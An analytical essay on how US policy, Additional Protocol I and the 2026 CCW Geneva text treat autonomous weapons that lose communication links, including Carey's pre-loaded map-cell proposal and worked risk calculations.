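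This makes the American standard more practical than one that cannot be met whenever an opponent jams communications. It also makes the standard hard to enforce, because an official who thinks a weapon leaves too little to human judgment has no fixed measure to apply. Article 36 rejected this kind of control in its 2013 paper.

American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive bans no particular weapon. According to Just Security's reading of the directive, the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Both can be correct if no such weapon has passed the senior review, but the United States could still approve one later without changing the directive.

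### Testing with the link cut

The Pentagon has a separate testing manual for these systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, but the directive sets the basic duties. Testers must confirm that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, which must include jamming if the weapon depends on radio.

They must also examine its "operating states", meaning the conditions it can be in, and how it moves from one to another. A simple armed drone might have four:

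- linked and waiting for approval
- linked and approved to attack
- out of contact and waiting
- out of contact with an earlier approval

A tester can cut the link in each state and record what the drone does next. The dangerous result is an attack by a drone that was waiting for approval when it lost contact. If a software update adds another state, such as searching for a replacement target, the directive calls for further tests.

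Testing takes much more work when several machines operate together. Six such drones have 4⁶, or 4,096, possible combinations of states, even before the testers vary the terrain, the targets or the jamming. The testers can't try them all, so they have to choose those most likely to cause harm. A good first test would be a team in which half the drones have received an order to stop and the rest have not.

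Even thorough testing leaves some risk. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This is sensible, because removing all risk would require a weapon that never fires, which would be useless. However, the directive doesn't state what level is acceptable.

Compliance is another weak point. In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials said that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The administration's 2027 budget request also proposed cutting two-thirds of the funding for the office that oversees operational testing (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

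### The update ordered in June 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text. By law, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons, but the public may learn of it later.

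The memorandum doesn't mention lost communications. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be both "controllable" and "robust", and jamming can bring these requirements into conflict. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which an operator cannot do without a link. Robustness means that the system keeps performing in varied conditions, including ones it wasn't designed for, which favours a drone that continues operating without contact. An update could specify which requirement takes priority when a weapon loses contact.

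The Pentagon is preparing to use many more uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new command that would unite the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by October 2027. The milestones she reports cover robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not the directive.

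The order to update the directive came during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk. A California judge ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

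### Tighter definitions or more freedom

Just Security recommends that the Pentagon keep the directive's structure but explain how narrowly an operator must define a target group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the larger change of treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

That proposal matters for mixed teams. Suppose two drones have lost contact with every human operator but can still communicate with each other. Software on the first finds a rocket launcher and assigns it to the second, which attacks. On its own, the second drone seems semi-autonomous because it attacked only the target it was assigned. But the directive defines an operator as a person, and no person selected the launcher. Together, the two drones have done what drone C did alone. Reviewing each machine separately could miss this, but reviewing the whole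 team would take longer and cost more.

Supporters of giving weapons more autonomy point out that adversaries are developing autonomous weapons too, and that such weapons could fight where jamming stops others. If every drone has to wait for an operator, a jammer protects the drone's target. The American government has also argued that automated targeting can be more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk.

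These are good arguments against a ban but weaker ones against clear definitions. The Pentagon can build drone C under the present rules if senior officials approve it, and it can waive their review when the need is urgent. A clearer definition would mainly stop drone C from avoiding review by being described as drone B.

The need to update weapons quickly is a better reason for more freedom. The directive requires a new review when changes to an autonomous weapon's software, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. If an opponent changed jamming methods every few weeks, these reviews could become frequent. Officials could reduce the delay by approving a range of changes in advance, as long as none of them expanded what the weapon may attack.

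Congress has considered stricter rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would write the senior review into law. According to Liang, it would also require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, a fail-safe for returning to manual control and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

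The Senate draft's effect under jamming would depend on when supervision has to be possible. If it must be possible throughout an attack, even drone A fails the requirement once its link drops. If it need only be possible while the link works, the requirement adds little when people have the least control. A new directive could deal with this more directly by requiring every programme to state what its weapon may attack after losing contact and how long an operator's selection of a target group remains valid.

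## International law and the 2026 Geneva text

A new directive would bind only American forces. The law of armed conflict applies more widely, and one of its rules depends on somebody being able to call off an attack after it has begun. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

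Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States and Türkiye have not, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to be customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

### Cancelling an attack that nobody can reach

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check the target before launch and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. The clause on cancelling an attack doesn't specify who must act, so it can be read in two ways when a weapon is out of contact.

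On the narrow reading, a person breaches the duty only if they know that something has changed and have the means to act. Britain took this view when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel. On the wider reading, a commander who expects to lose contact must choose a weapon that someone can still stop.

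The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the test case of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to civilian use before the strike. Suppose a drone leaves to attack the bus at 9:00, while soldiers are aboard. Jamming cuts the link at 9:05, civilians replace the soldiers at 9:10, and the drone hits the bus at 9:20. On the narrow reading, nobody has breached the duty to cancel, because nobody who could have canceled the attack knew that civilians had replaced the soldiers. On the wider reading, the commander may have broken the law at 9:00 by sending a weapon that was likely to lose contact against a target that could become civilian within minutes.

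The narrow reading fits the words, since something can "become apparent" only to someone. It also fits long practice, because armies have long fired shells that they cannot call back. But it requires more of people than it may seem to. If operators lose the drone's picture but an observer near the road reports civilians boarding, the change has become apparent, and anyone able to transmit a stop order must try, even if it may not get through.

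The narrow reading of the duty to cancel an attack makes little sense for a rule meant to protect civilians, because it gives a force fewer duties the less the force can see and do. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly had no antennas for contact with an operator. If the narrow reading were the whole law, leaving out the antennas would have freed the drones' users from the duty to cancel the attack, though not from the ban on attacking civilians.

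Another part of the same article supports the wider reading by requiring planners to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing how to attack. This reading would not outlaw artillery, because the duty is to reduce civilian harm, which depends on how much can change before impact. For example, if civilian vehicles pass a target at random, six an hour on average, one is more likely to arrive before impact when the weapon takes longer to reach the target.

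Chance that at least one arrives = 1 − e^(−6 × hours without contact)

The chance is about 3% for a drone that is out of contact for its last 20 seconds, about 12% for 80 seconds, and about 78% for 15 minutes. A commander might reasonably accept a 3% chance for an important target but would need a much better reason to accept 78%.

The wider reading is vulnerable because of the word "feasible", which means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If the target is 12 kilometres away and a fibre-optic drone is available, the commander can use a weapon that a pilot can stop until the last second. At 60 kilometres no cable reaches, and the alternatives may be a drone that nobody can recall, a larger missile or waiting. Using the drone may even be the most careful of the three options. A force that never bought weapons it could stop can also say that it had none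 to use. The protocol's Article 36, which gave the campaign group its name, helps a little because it requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

The narrow reading better describes the duty to cancel, and the wider reading better describes the duty to take precautions. Both duties can apply to the same attack. In the bus example, the operator who lost contact at 9:05 has probably done nothing wrong, but the commander still has to justify the launch.

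### From the December draft to the September text

Neither duty mentions autonomous weapons. States have been discussing rules for them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch.

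The United Nations' disarmament office lists drafts from December 2025 and from June, July and September 2026 (UNODA, 2026). According to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), the experts reached consensus during the night of Friday 4 September. Their report to the convention's Review Conference is not binding in itself, and they asked the conference to endorse it.

The adopted text describes autonomous weapons by what they can do. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair said a few hours before adoption that whether the text covers a weapon does not depend on the weapon's purpose or main function. A drone that asks for approval while its link works, but can find and attack targets when jamming cuts the link, therefore counts as autonomous from the start. Under American policy, classification depends more on how the user intends to operate the weapon.

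The chair also said that people planning an attack have chosen a "specific group of targets" if they pick out a particular formation. If they name only a class of objects and the weapon selects which ones to attack, the weapon is autonomous. This distinction is close to the American one and, like it, doesn't specify how long a group remains specific once its members scatter.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, went further than the version that states adopted.

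| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law that human control must serve | International law, especially humanitarian law | International humanitarian law |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Ethics | Commanders must give it "due regard" | No reference |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | None that are significant without a person | Absent, according to France |

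Human Rights Watch reports the first three changes in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It adds that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The July draft had required all four, as the ICRC noted with approval.

The removal of design and development from the text is probably the most serious of these changes for a weapon out of contact. Engineers must build a weapon that someone can stop before a commander can choose one. The removal of traceability also matters for anyone investigating an attack made during an outage.

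On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph from the December draft which said that states should not make, buy, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Germany, Austria, Brazil and several others recorded their regret.

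The same day's draft added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgment. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference and could excuse attacks that nobody monitored during intense fighting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the practical measures as "an optional menu". The objection has merit, because jamming by definition makes supervision unfeasible. But the law already applies the word "feasible" to precautions, and armies would ignore a rule that demanded the impossible. A better draft would separate what is feasible before launch from what is feasible afterwards, so that jamming could excuse only lapses in supervision after launch.

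### Five measures without a link

The December draft gives the practical measures in full and records them as provisionally agreed. Delegates were still negotiating these paragraphs on the evening before adoption, so the adopted wording may differ. A week later, Panama complained that the report had lost some of its guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice.

| December measure | Still works without a link | Stops working |
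|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the law | The assessment made before launch | Any new assessment |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | The limits, if the weapon can apply them | Tightening them |
| No significant change to the mission by the weapon itself | The ban | Human approval of a sensible change |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" an automatic mechanism | The automatic mechanism | A stop order |
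| A defined perimeter, and only military objects as targets | The perimeter and the target description | A human check that the object is still military |

Everything in the middle column is something people did before launch. How well it holds up depends on details that the draft leaves open.

If both links fail while a fighter pilot is handing a drone over to a distant command post, the pilot and the staff there may each believe the other is in charge. The chain of command stays intact only if the force has already decided who is responsible during a handover.

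A limit on the number of attacks is easy to apply to one drone but harder to apply to a team. If six drones may make three attacks between them and jamming cuts them off from one another, none of them can track how many attacks the others have made. If each applies the team's limit to itself, they could make 18. The commander can prevent this by allowing three of the drones one attack each, but one of those three may find no target while a fourth drone, which isn't permitted to attack, has one in view.

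The ban on significant changes to the mission is less strict when the mission is broad. Switching from one rocket launcher to another is a significant change if the drone's mission is to attack the first launcher, but no change at all if its mission is to attack any launcher in the valley. A force could therefore comply by writing broad missions, which would leave more decisions to the machine than a narrow mission with some freedom to adapt.

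It isn't clear what happened to this measure. On 4 September Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters. It said the paragraph allowed autonomous functions within limits a human had authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". A week later, France listed restrictions on weapons changing their own mission parameters among the missing elements, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. The measure may have been dropped in the last hours, or stayed in a form that France thought too weak to count.

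Türkiye's mention of self-protection also needs a limit. A drone that changes course to avoid a missile protects itself without choosing a target, but one that attacks the radar guiding the missile has chosen a target that its commander may never have considered.

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus or a house that was a military target may stop being one during a 20-minute communications outage, but a tank is still a military object. The restriction would therefore do more than most to protect civilians when nobody can check the target again. The ICRC said that earlier drafts contained it (the December wording was "military objects") but that the July draft did not.

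The restriction would have a military drawback, because a force fighting opponents who travel in pickup trucks could not use autonomous weapons against those trucks. It also would not protect a tank crew trying to surrender. The ICRC proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering.

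### Two words in the deactivation measure

The December draft calls for states to ensure timely deactivation of autonomous weapons "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. The "and/or" lets each state choose whether a weapon must have both a way for someone to stop it and an automatic mechanism, or only one of the two.

Suppose a drone has 20 minutes to find and attack a target. In the first case below, the link works throughout. In the other two, jamming cuts it in minute 8.

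| What can stop the drone | Civilians arrive in minute 11, link working | Civilians arrive in minute 11, link jammed | No target by minute 20, link jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop order | Yes | No | No |
| A 20-minute timer | No | No | Yes |
| A stop order or a timer | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stop order or the loss of contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four designs satisfy the draft, even the drone with only a timer, which no person can stop at any point in the flight, with or without jamming. That drone also cannot meet Article 57's requirement to stop because of something that has just become apparent.

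The draft doesn't define its terms, but the 1996 protocol on mines, which belongs to the same convention, does. Under that protocol, a munition deactivates itself when a component, such as its battery, runs out for good. A small electric drone might then meet the draft's measure simply because it can't fly for more than half an hour, although its warhead could still be dangerous on the ground. The protocol is stricter about anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance, which must have both a self-destruct mechanism and a backup that deactivates them.

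Only the design that stops when it loses contact protects the civilians in all three cases, but it also allows jamming to defeat the weapon. That tradeoff may be acceptable near a busy road, but it probably isn't against a warship far from any other traffic.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would be a modest improvement. Someone could then stop the drone while the link worked, and a timer would shorten the time it could do harm after the link failed. The change would affect few existing missiles, since an operator usually picks their targets and the text doesn't treat such missiles as autonomous. The change still wouldn't help the civilians who arrive in minute 11 while the link is down, because only the choice of weapon and the limits set before launch affect their safety.

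### What states and the Red Cross want

Türkiye went furthest in stating what the text does not require. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not demand "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

This reading of the draft is probably right. None of the December measures requires a person to be in contact throughout an attack, and "and/or" suggests that the drafters expected some weapons to be out of contact. Italy, which welcomed the result, said people exercise human judgment and control "directly or indirectly". But few people argue for control at every phase. The harder disagreement is over the minutes after a target has changed, which Türkiye's statement doesn't address.

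Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control an important element but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. A state could then count a timer as human control over a weapon that spends a month searching for targets, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting.

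The United States praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on human judgment. It wanted several more years of expert work, including on when states should review modified weapons. It also wanted voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. These exchanges could be useful if states disclosed what their weapons do after losing contact, but an opponent able to jam communications would also want that information.

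By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 parties. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle anything and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC also called for negotiations in 2027. It wanted several additions to the July draft but considered it a sufficient basis for starting.

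Supporters of a treaty have the better case on one gap in existing law, which requires feasible precautions but doesn't specify whether a weapon that will probably lose contact needs a stop order, a timer or neither. Each state decides for itself, and civilians under a drone have no way of knowing what it has decided. The argument against a treaty is that one without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the countries developing these weapons fastest. That is the usual argument for staying within the CCW, where both countries take part and either can block an agreement.

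### The decision of November 2026

Before the Review Conference met in Geneva, a group of seven countries wanted 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

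The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news site Jurist, the parties instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations.

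Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts are now to draft an instrument rather than elements of one, but they may spend two more years on a text that no state has to follow.

Even a non-binding text could affect how lawyers apply Article 57. If most armed forces fitted their autonomous weapons with both a stop order and an automatic mechanism, a commander who used one without them would find it harder to argue that nothing better was feasible. That depends on the experts replacing "and/or" with a clear requirement, which will again need the agreement of the United States and Russia.

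## Limits of place and time loaded before launch

Limits on area and duration are among the few measures in the Geneva text that still work when nobody can communicate with the weapon. Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, wants to make these limits the main safeguard. He argued from the war in Ukraine that human approval of every attack is finished. Under his proposal, which the Lieber Institute at West Point published in August 2026, commanders would decide before launch how much freedom a machine has in each part of the battlefield. The machine would then apply those decisions by tracking its position and the time.

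### Cells, ratings and ceilings

A commander first selects a program, Carey's term for everything a weapon has orders to do before it attacks. The program covers the types of target the weapon may engage, the rules it applies and its level of autonomy. The commander also divides the area of operations into cells on a map, rates the risk in each and sets a maximum level of autonomy there for a limited time. Each type of weapon has a certified rating for how well it can carry out each program. What a drone may do therefore depends on the cell, the time and its rating.

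If a cell contains no civilians and no friendly troops, a drone certified to attack rocket launchers without human control may attack any launcher it finds there during the time window. Less autonomy is allowed if the cell contains a hospital. A drone with a high enough rating may still choose targets there, but any other drone needs direct human control.

Carey's example is a drone that crosses an inhabited village, a friendly platoon's position and an empty stretch of enemy territory in one flight. A commander might fill in the map like this (the ratings and times are illustrative):

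| Cell | Drone with a basic rating | Drone with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Empty enemy territory, 14:00–14:30 | May attack rocket launchers | May attack rocket launchers |
| The same territory after 14:30 | Only with a person's approval | Only with a person's approval |
| Ground near a hospital, 14:00–14:30 | Only with a person's approval | May attack rocket launchers |
| Village | Only with a person's approval | Only with a person's approval |
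| Friendly platoon's position | Only with a person's approval | Only with a person's approval |

When the link is down, "only with a person's approval" means no attack.

None of this needs a link after launch. An inertial navigation system works out the drone's position from its own measured movements, and an onboard clock gives the time, so jamming affects neither. Carey adds a fail-safe, in which the drone drops to its most restrictive mode when a window closes or it crosses a boundary, and stays there until someone loads a new designation. Read literally, this rule would stop the drone in his example from using the third cell, because it has already crossed two boundaries. He probably means the boundary to be the outer edge of the area the commander has classified.

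The force keeps a record of each boundary's author, rating, timestamp and expiry, which remains available whatever happens to the drone. If an attack goes wrong, investigators could use these records to check whether the commander classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon was certified honestly.

### Preset modes and marked areas

Carey's model for choosing a program comes from American Aegis warships, whose combat system tracks incoming aircraft and missiles and directs the ship's weapons against them. The commander selects among preset modes, called doctrines, rather than approving every interception. The doctrines give the system more or less autonomy against different expected threats. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, formerly in charge of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, says that about 40 militaries have deployed them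 since the early 1980s.

Carey doubts that preset modes alone would work for attack drones. A warship is slow and mostly defensive, and has many people for each machine. The right program for a swarm may change from one street to the next, and a commander who has lost the link can't change it. An Aegis commander is also aboard the ship, so jamming can't stop the commander from choosing the mode.

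The same difficulty affects a proposal by David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Under his proposal, commanders would give numerical weights to the items on a law-of-war checklist, and the machine would use those weights to choose its actions. A log would show which commander had set the weights, but a commander could not adjust them during an outage.

Carey's answer is the map, which he compares to several kinds of marked area that armed forces already use. He cites kill boxes, which commanders open and close for attack at set times, as well as no-fire areas, restricted operations zones and declared minefields. These support his scheme to different degrees. A no-fire area loaded into a drone can only prevent attacks. A kill box permits attacks, but a pilot who enters one can still look at a target before firing. A minefield is the closest comparison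 to one of Carey's open cells, and the least reassuring, because nobody checks the target before a mine explodes. Mines can also stay dangerous long after the commander's reason for laying them has gone, so the expiry time is especially important in Carey's scheme.

A better precedent is the Swedish BONUS artillery shell. It releases two submunitions that find armoured vehicles by themselves within an area of up to 32,000 square metres, according to ASDNews' *BAE Systems secures contract with Swedish Armed Forces* (2025). That is a circle about 200 metres across. The gunners choose only the area, so armies already accept leaving the choice of vehicle to the weapon when the area is small and the search is short. The BONUS search lasts only as long as the submunitions take to fall, whereas one of Carey's cells might stay open for half an hour.

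The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that Australian, American and British troops sent drones to search a location during an exercise on Salisbury Plain in June 2026. Swarming software divided the ground among the drones, which picked out targets in the woods by themselves.

### The strike in Sweden

In January 2026, BAE Systems' small drone ALMA detected several objects on a snow-covered Swedish test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive, according to Шподарева. Its onboard software came from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. People had defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

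"NATO-backed" overstates the alliance's role. Scaleout won a place in NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, in February 2025 with a project on aerial reconnaissance, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). Scaleout describes the project as a way to improve situational awareness and decision-making. NATO does not appear to have published an account of the strike. BAE's press release on the three-day event in Karlskoga, which about 20 start-ups and technology companies attended, does not mention the strike either.

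*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), published by the maker, Scaleout, describes a test at Karlskoga at −18°C. A single drone detected vehicles, estimated their positions, ranked them and pursued one, with no operator involved during the pursuit. When it lost sight of its target, it flew to the last known position and searched from there. It located the target to within 1 or 2 metres by combining several sightings. The drone ranked the vehicles by a weighted score, using criteria that people can set for each mission. If a higher-ranking object appears during the flight, the drone can switch to it without human approval.

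Scaleout's account does not mention a map or the release of a weapon. It also names a different drone, the Airolit S1, and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle). The press and the company may be describing separate flights from the same demonstration. The company's account is good evidence for the search and pursuit, but the public evidence that the drone bombed a target it had picked comes from press reports.

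The accounts also differ on the link. Шподарева reports a continuous connection throughout the exercise. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that the object-recognition software ran on the drone "without connectivity". Both can be right if the standby pilot had a link that the software did not use. In that case, the test showed that the drone did not need outside computing power, but not what it would do after losing contact with a pilot who wanted to stop it.

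Carey's scheme depends mainly on what happens at the edges of a cell and the end of a time window. Neither Scaleout nor Шподарева describes the drone reaching a boundary, running out of time or meeting civilians or decoys. It is also unclear whether the drone flew without satellite navigation, since Scaleout lists GPS drift as a source of error. A useful next test would park the highest-ranking vehicle 50 metres outside the permitted area, switch off satellite navigation and check whether the drone leaves that vehicle alone.

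### How navigation error shrinks a cell

Without satellites or landmarks, an inertial system's position estimate drifts as the drone flies. Carey treats this drift as measurable. A drone whose uncertainty is too large for a cell should not be certified to operate autonomously there.

Suppose the error is at most 1% of the distance flown. To be sure a target lies inside the cell, the drone must stay at least the full error away from each edge.

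Usable width = width of the cell − 2 × (1% × distance flown)

After 8 kilometres the error is 80 metres, so a cell 300 metres wide keeps 140 metres of usable width.

| Distance flown | Error | Usable width of a 300-metre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 40 m | 220 m |
| 8 km | 80 m | 140 m |
| 12 km | 120 m | 60 m |
| 15 km | 150 m | None |

If the cell is square, the drone loses width in both directions, and after 8 kilometres it can use only about 22% of the area. The error keeps growing while the drone circles searching for a target. At 25 metres a second, a drone that arrives after 8 kilometres has 4 minutes 40 seconds before the usable width falls to zero, even if the commander's time window is longer.

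The estimate assumes that 80 metres is the largest possible error. If 80 metres is instead the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, a target that appears 80 metres inside one edge has about a 16% chance of lying beyond it. Doubling the margin to 160 metres cuts that chance to about 2%, but a 300-metre cell is too narrow for a 160-metre margin on each side.

Moving targets are harder still. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour crosses 140 metres in 10 seconds, while a drone that locks on from 500 metres away needs 20 seconds to reach it, so the truck would leave the usable area before the drone arrived. Small cells therefore suit parked vehicles and fixed equipment, but a force trying to hit moving targets will want larger cells.

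Carey's reply on navigation largely holds, because engineers can measure drift and a drone that recognises a landmark can correct its position. But the reply covers only the loss of satellite signals. To cover false signals, certifiers would also have to test whether a drone detects when its satellite and inertial positions disagree.

### How long a permission stays current

The length of the window depends on how quickly the facts behind it change. In a second illustration, events that would forbid an attack, such as civilians or friendly troops entering the cell, occur at random, on average once every ten hours.

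Chance that the permission is out of date after t hours = 1 − e^(−t/10)

If the commander accepts a 5% chance, e^(−t/10) = 0.95, which gives t = 0.51 hours, or about 31 minutes. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Average time between facts that forbid an attack | Window at 5% tolerance | Window at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 10 hours | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
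| 100 hours | 5 hours 8 minutes | 1 hour |

The 5% chance applies at the end of the window. For an attack at a random moment within the window, the average chance is about 2.5%.

The time limit should run from the last good look at the cell, not from the commander's signature. If the surveillance picture is 20 minutes old when the commander opens the cell, 11 minutes remain. A drone that then flies 8 kilometres at 25 metres a second uses more than 5 of those minutes, leaving less than 6 to search.

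Risk also adds up across cells. With 20 cells open for 31 minutes each, the chance that at least one permission is out of date by the end is about 64%, if events in different cells are independent. Events are often linked, however, because a family that flees one cell may drive through five others. Civilian movement also varies during the day. A commander who knows when people travel to market could close the cells along their route at those hours, which would probably protect more people than a more exact formula.

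### Where Carey's replies hold

Carey accepts that keeping the designations right as the battle moves "is the real work". He relies on the expiry time to protect civilians who arrive after an area is designated. This works reasonably well where civilians are rare, such as the belt along the Ukrainian front where drones have made movement extremely dangerous, but badly on a road in regular use, where an expiry time short enough to be safe may be shorter than the drone's flight.

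Carey argues against relying on preset modes because a program is insufficient if the commander cannot change it when it matters. The same objection applies to his map, because a commander who has lost the link cannot close a cell. The expiry does not protect a family that enters the cell before the window ends.

A cell may also have been unsafe from the start because the intelligence was wrong. As Carey points out, military staffs already produce and use the information his map requires, but an open cell depends more on the accuracy of that information than a kill box does. A pilot who sees a bus in the kill box can correct the staff's mistake, while a drone certified only to recognise rocket launchers may overlook the bus next to one. A wrong entry also affects every drone that carries the map. TechRadar quotes Hellander's warning that targeting from "a partial or stale picture is risky".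 A force could reduce the danger by assuming that civilians are present in any cell nobody has observed recently.

A map loaded before launch does not prevent a wrongful strike when the commander sends the weapon to a place that should not be attacked, as Russia did when it sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

Workload would be one reason to widen the cells, but wider cells save work only if the commander accepts more risk. A sector 10 kilometres by 10 holds about 1,100 cells that are 300 metres wide. Renewing them all every 31 minutes would take some 2,150 decisions an hour, or 36 officers if each decision took a minute. With cells 1 kilometre wide, 100 cells cover the sector and three or four officers could do the work. But each cell then has 11 times the area. If civilians and friendly troops turn up in proportion to area, the chance that a cell's permission is outdated after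 31 minutes rises from 5% to 43%. Bringing it back to 5% would require renewing each permission in less than 3 minutes, which takes about as many decisions as the smaller cells did.

Carey offers two partial answers. Naming an author for every boundary gives officers a reason to be careful, at least if someone checks the records. He also says that commanders can size cells so that a person can review them deliberately. That is realistic if they open only a few, since one officer could manage the 39 or so decisions an hour that 20 cells need, but not for a whole front.

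At that scale, software would probably draft the map. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells as conditions change, and would welcome its drafts as long as people make the final designations. But an officer can sign a machine's map as quickly as a pilot can approve its targets, so this brings back the rushed approvals Carey wanted to escape. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, and short decision times together turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Carey's version is better on this point because an officer planning a mission usually has more time than a pilot has during an attack, but the advantage shrinks as windows get shorter.

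Carey's weakest reply concerns certification. He concedes that ratings are no guarantee and that certification will never be perfect, and calls this a challenge to face. This is true of every weapon, but his scheme relies on certification more than most, because a high rating replaces the person who would have looked at the target. To be 95% confident that a drone picks a wrong target in fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need 299 consecutive independent trials without a wrong choice, but in the Ukrainian test of September 2026, each maker had up to three attempts.

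Ratings can also go out of date. Scaleout acknowledges that Arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target degrade a recognition model over time, and its platform can send updated models to whole swarms. An updated model may behave differently from the one that earned the rating. Hellander describes sensible precautions, including testing the new model against a benchmark, running it alongside the old one and having an operator approve it. Certifiers would still have to decide which updates require new trials. Barring autonomous attacks near hospitals, whatever the rating, would make Carey's scheme less dangerous if a certificate proved wrong.

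### Deciding about a place and deciding about an attack

Carey argues that the law's main tests are mostly about a target's surroundings. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, and proportionality requires them to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Both depend on where civilians are and what a strike in a given place would risk.

This is convincing for a cell that really is empty of civilians and their property. With no civilian harm to weigh, the commander can settle proportionality before launch without knowing which launcher the drone will find. The questions that remain at the moment of attack are whether the object is a launcher and whether its crew is trying to surrender. Certification addresses the first question, but the cell's rating does not address the second, since Carey defines low risk by the absence of civilians and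 friendly forces.
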